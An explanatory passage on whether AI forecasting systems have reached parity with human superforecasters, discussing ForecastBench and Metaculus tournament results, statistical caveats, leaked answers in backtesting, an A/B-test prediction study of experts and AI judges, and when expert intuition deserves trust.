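In spring 2026, superforecasters were still clearly ahead on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 compared with 0.059 for the best AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. Cassi AI's system did best. For the first time, an AI system ranked above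 the superforecasters on market questions.

The p-values for these comparisons were 0.41 for Cassi's system, about 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. As with human parity in translation, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

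The human scores are also old, since the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, they and the latest models have no questions in common, so the benchmark adjusts each score for the estimated difficulty of the questions. For example, superforecasters might average 0.10, where lower is better, on questions where a typical forecaster gets 0.16, and a model might average 0.08 on questions where a typical forecaster gets 0.12. The superforecasters would rank higher despite their worse raw score, because they beat the typical forecaster by 0.06 and the model did so by only 0.04. The accuracy of the ranking therefore depends on the accuracy of the difficulty estimates.

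The human baseline for market questions is also small. *The copier line* reports that it covers 57 resolved market questions, compared with 521 dataset questions, though the two kinds count equally in the overall score. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average over 57 has a margin of error of about 0.026, which is larger than the gap on market questions in the spring.

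Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in disputing the parity claim, but some of its objections are strong. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which research has found to be more accurate. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the benchmark had shown it. A model that repeats the market's price will score about as well as the people who set that price, without adding any information. It is unclear whether the leading systems of 2026 do this.

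Good Judgment's own evidence that superforecasters beat the market and AI is weaker. Before the US central bank's decision in September 2025, the superforecasters put the chance of an interest-rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The bank did cut rates, but a forecast of 100% beat a forecast of 90% by only 0.01 on the Brier score, and one such question can't show who has better judgement.

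Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster's concern that, with enough evaluations, one AI system will eventually pass the human score by chance. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of passing it by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

The forecasting platform Metaculus guards against this in its own tournaments. In the first third of 2026, 173 AI forecasting systems, or bots, competed on 297 questions. Ten of Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, a selected group of accurate people, answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten best bots as a team based on their results on the other questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions could not affect which bots it chose. It also hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots could not copy them.

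For each question, the platform combined each team's forecasts and compared the two results. A negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest result alongside the earlier ones.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Pros significantly ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
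| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

This is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench provides, because people and bots answered the same questions at the same time. The earlier seasons also show that about a hundred questions were enough to detect a large human lead. In spring 2026 the 95% range was −4.87 to 2.37, which rules out a gap similar to that of 2025 but is consistent with a small lead for either side.

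The result still depends on the measure. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the averages were nearly equal. Counting wins, as in the law professors' comparison, would have put the Pros clearly ahead. People also did better individually than as a team. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. Winning against so many entrants takes luck as well as skill, so this result is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thought in 2025 that models could not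 compete with the best people, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he writes that they now come close.

### Leaked answers and questions that never resolve

A forecasting test works only if the forecaster doesn't already know the answer. Researchers often save time by asking a model about past events, a method called backtesting. But the model may have read about the event in training, or a web search may bring up a page that was edited after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming AI had beaten superforecasters relied on backtesting.

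Even a small leak of answers to a model can reverse a result. Suppose a model would have a Brier score of 0.15 without leaked answers, and the experts score 0.13. If the model remembers the answer to one question in five and gets it exactly right, its score falls to 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.12, and it appears to beat the experts. Questions about the future prevent this, as Metaculus (2026) argues, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made.

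But later events can't settle every forecast. Policymakers often want to know what would happen if they took some action, such as cutting the police budget. The forecast never resolves if they don't act, and if they do, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, just as nobody sees the effect of a treatment a doctor didn't give. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialists its author consulted thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such conditional questions. The tournament results therefore can't support a claim that AI gives better policy advice.

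### Experts who agreed but were right half the time

Companies often test a change to a web page by showing each visitor one of two versions at random and counting how many buy something or sign up. These experiments, known as A/B tests, can show whether experts correctly predicted how visitors would respond to a design.

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, showed 15 experts screenshots from 50 past A/B tests and asked which version had won. All the experts had run A/B tests for at least two years. The original page had won half the tests and the new version the other half, and every result was statistically significant. Dooskin excluded answers about tests that an expert recognised, which left 740 answers.

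The experts were right 48.5% of the time, which is about chance. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests, and the answers they felt confident about were right 49.3% of the time. Yet they agreed with one another well above chance, with an average pairwise κ of 0.53.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

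If two experts each pick the new version half the time, they agree on half the tests by chance. A κ of 0.53 means they agree on about 76.5% of them, since (0.765 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.53. So two experts usually gave the same answer, but that answer was right about half the time.

The experts' answers were so similar that 15 of them gave only about as much information as two independent experts would have. The usual formula for the effective number of independent opinions is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between their answers. For 15 experts and a correlation of 0.54, the result is about 1.8. At that correlation it stays below 1.9 however large the panel is, so recruiting more experts of the same kind would have added little.

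The formula used to explain the high reliability of 17 law professors' average grade would give these 15 experts a reliability of about 0.95. Another panel from the same profession would very probably have reached the same verdicts and been no more accurate.

Dooskin labels the finding exploratory, meaning it needs confirmation. With only 50 tests, a majority vote that was right 24 times is compatible with a true accuracy of about 35% to 61%. The experts saw only screenshots, whereas at work they would know the product and its customers. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells AI predictions of A/B tests, and low human scores make its product look better. Dooskin acknowledges this conflict of interest. The strong agreement among the experts is more certain than their exact accuracy.

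AI judges behaved in much the same way. On a larger set of tests, panels running on two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with each other at κ = 0.74, but their κ with the actual results was only about 0.2. The more expensive model did no better than the cheaper one. Screenshots may not contain enough information to predict what visitors will do, in which case a tie between models and experts would not be evidence of their relative skill.

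Plain accuracy would have hidden the AI judge's weakness. In one group of 33 tests on which the AI panel was unanimous, the new version had won 31. The panel was right on 25, or 75.8%, but it was wrong all six times it picked the original page, and it missed both of the original's wins. Always picking the new version would have scored 93.9%. The panel's κ was −0.10, slightly worse than chance.

Even a record of outcomes can contain opinions. The tests came from the agency's catalogue, and Dooskin found that 44% of the winners listed there came from experiments without a statistically significant result. In those cases, someone had picked the version that happened to be ahead. Gemini's κ was 0.141 on all the tests and 0.108 on the significant ones, which Dooskin takes as a sign that the model shared the profession's beliefs about good design. The difference is much too small to establish that,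 but the catalogue has this problem whatever explains the difference.

An earlier survey also found that practitioners predicted experiments poorly. According to Dooskin, Ron Kohavi, a specialist in online experiments, asked more than 200 of them about eight real A/B tests and offered a prize for six correct answers. Nobody won, and the average was 2.3 correct. Dooskin describes this as chance, which would be about right if each question had three possible answers, such as a win for A, a win for B, or no clear difference. At Google and Bing, only 10–20% of the changes that experts design improve the main measure when tested. Specialists' belief that something looked promising was weak evidence that it would work, as with the research ideas that lost their lead after about 100 hours of work each.

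### When expert intuition deserves trust

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out two conditions for trusting expert intuition. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* summarises them: the field must be regular enough for people to learn its patterns, and the expert must have practised for a long time with feedback. The same work cites James Shanteau's similar conclusion that experts do best when they can break a problem into parts and check their answers against a clear standard.

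The web designers seem to fail the first condition. They got feedback from their tests, but there may have been little to learn from it. Dooskin tried to predict winners using only how often similar types of change had won before, and got a κ of 0.015. If the same kind of change helps one site and hurts the next, experience can give designers strong shared beliefs without making those beliefs accurate.

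Radiologists are in a better position because cancers leave recognisable signs, but their feedback is uneven. A radiologist who calls a woman back can learn her biopsy result, while one who clears a scan may never hear about a tumour that another hospital finds a year later. Software trained on later diagnoses can learn from those cases, so it could plausibly surpass radiologists.

Forecasters get clear feedback on short-term questions but not on events decades away. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* cites Philip Tetlock's research, which found that expertise failed in long-range political prediction, but that superforecasters who used structured methods and checked their accuracy did much better than experts without such methods.

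The work also suggests that law and medicine arguably meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. That is plausible for diagnosing a common illness but less so for advice whose results take years to appear. The suggestion may be generous, since the work relies on expert opinion to build AI judges. Even where both conditions hold, they support trusting experts only on the kinds of cases those experts have learned from. A model's answer may rely on a pattern that no expert has had the chance to learn.

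### What it costs to wait

MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. It needed more than 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare. The two rates imply that its main result is based on about 175 interval cancers. A trial that measured deaths would have to be larger and longer, and hospitals might well have replaced the software before it ended.

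Forecasts resolve faster, but comparing two closely matched teams takes many of them. The spring results on Metaculus imply that the difference between the two teams' scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. The teams would have to answer about 1,300 shared questions for a true lead of one point to reach twice its standard error. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than four years, and the bots would change in that time. Consistency checks on forecasts give immediate results, but they only detect contradictions.

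Researchers can shorten the wait by choosing an earlier outcome, such as cancers found instead of deaths, or events in the next few months instead of the next decade. A model that beats experts on the earlier outcome may not beat them on the later one. The trial's higher detection rate was available well before the interval-cancer results, but it is still unclear how many of the extra cancers would ever have harmed the women.
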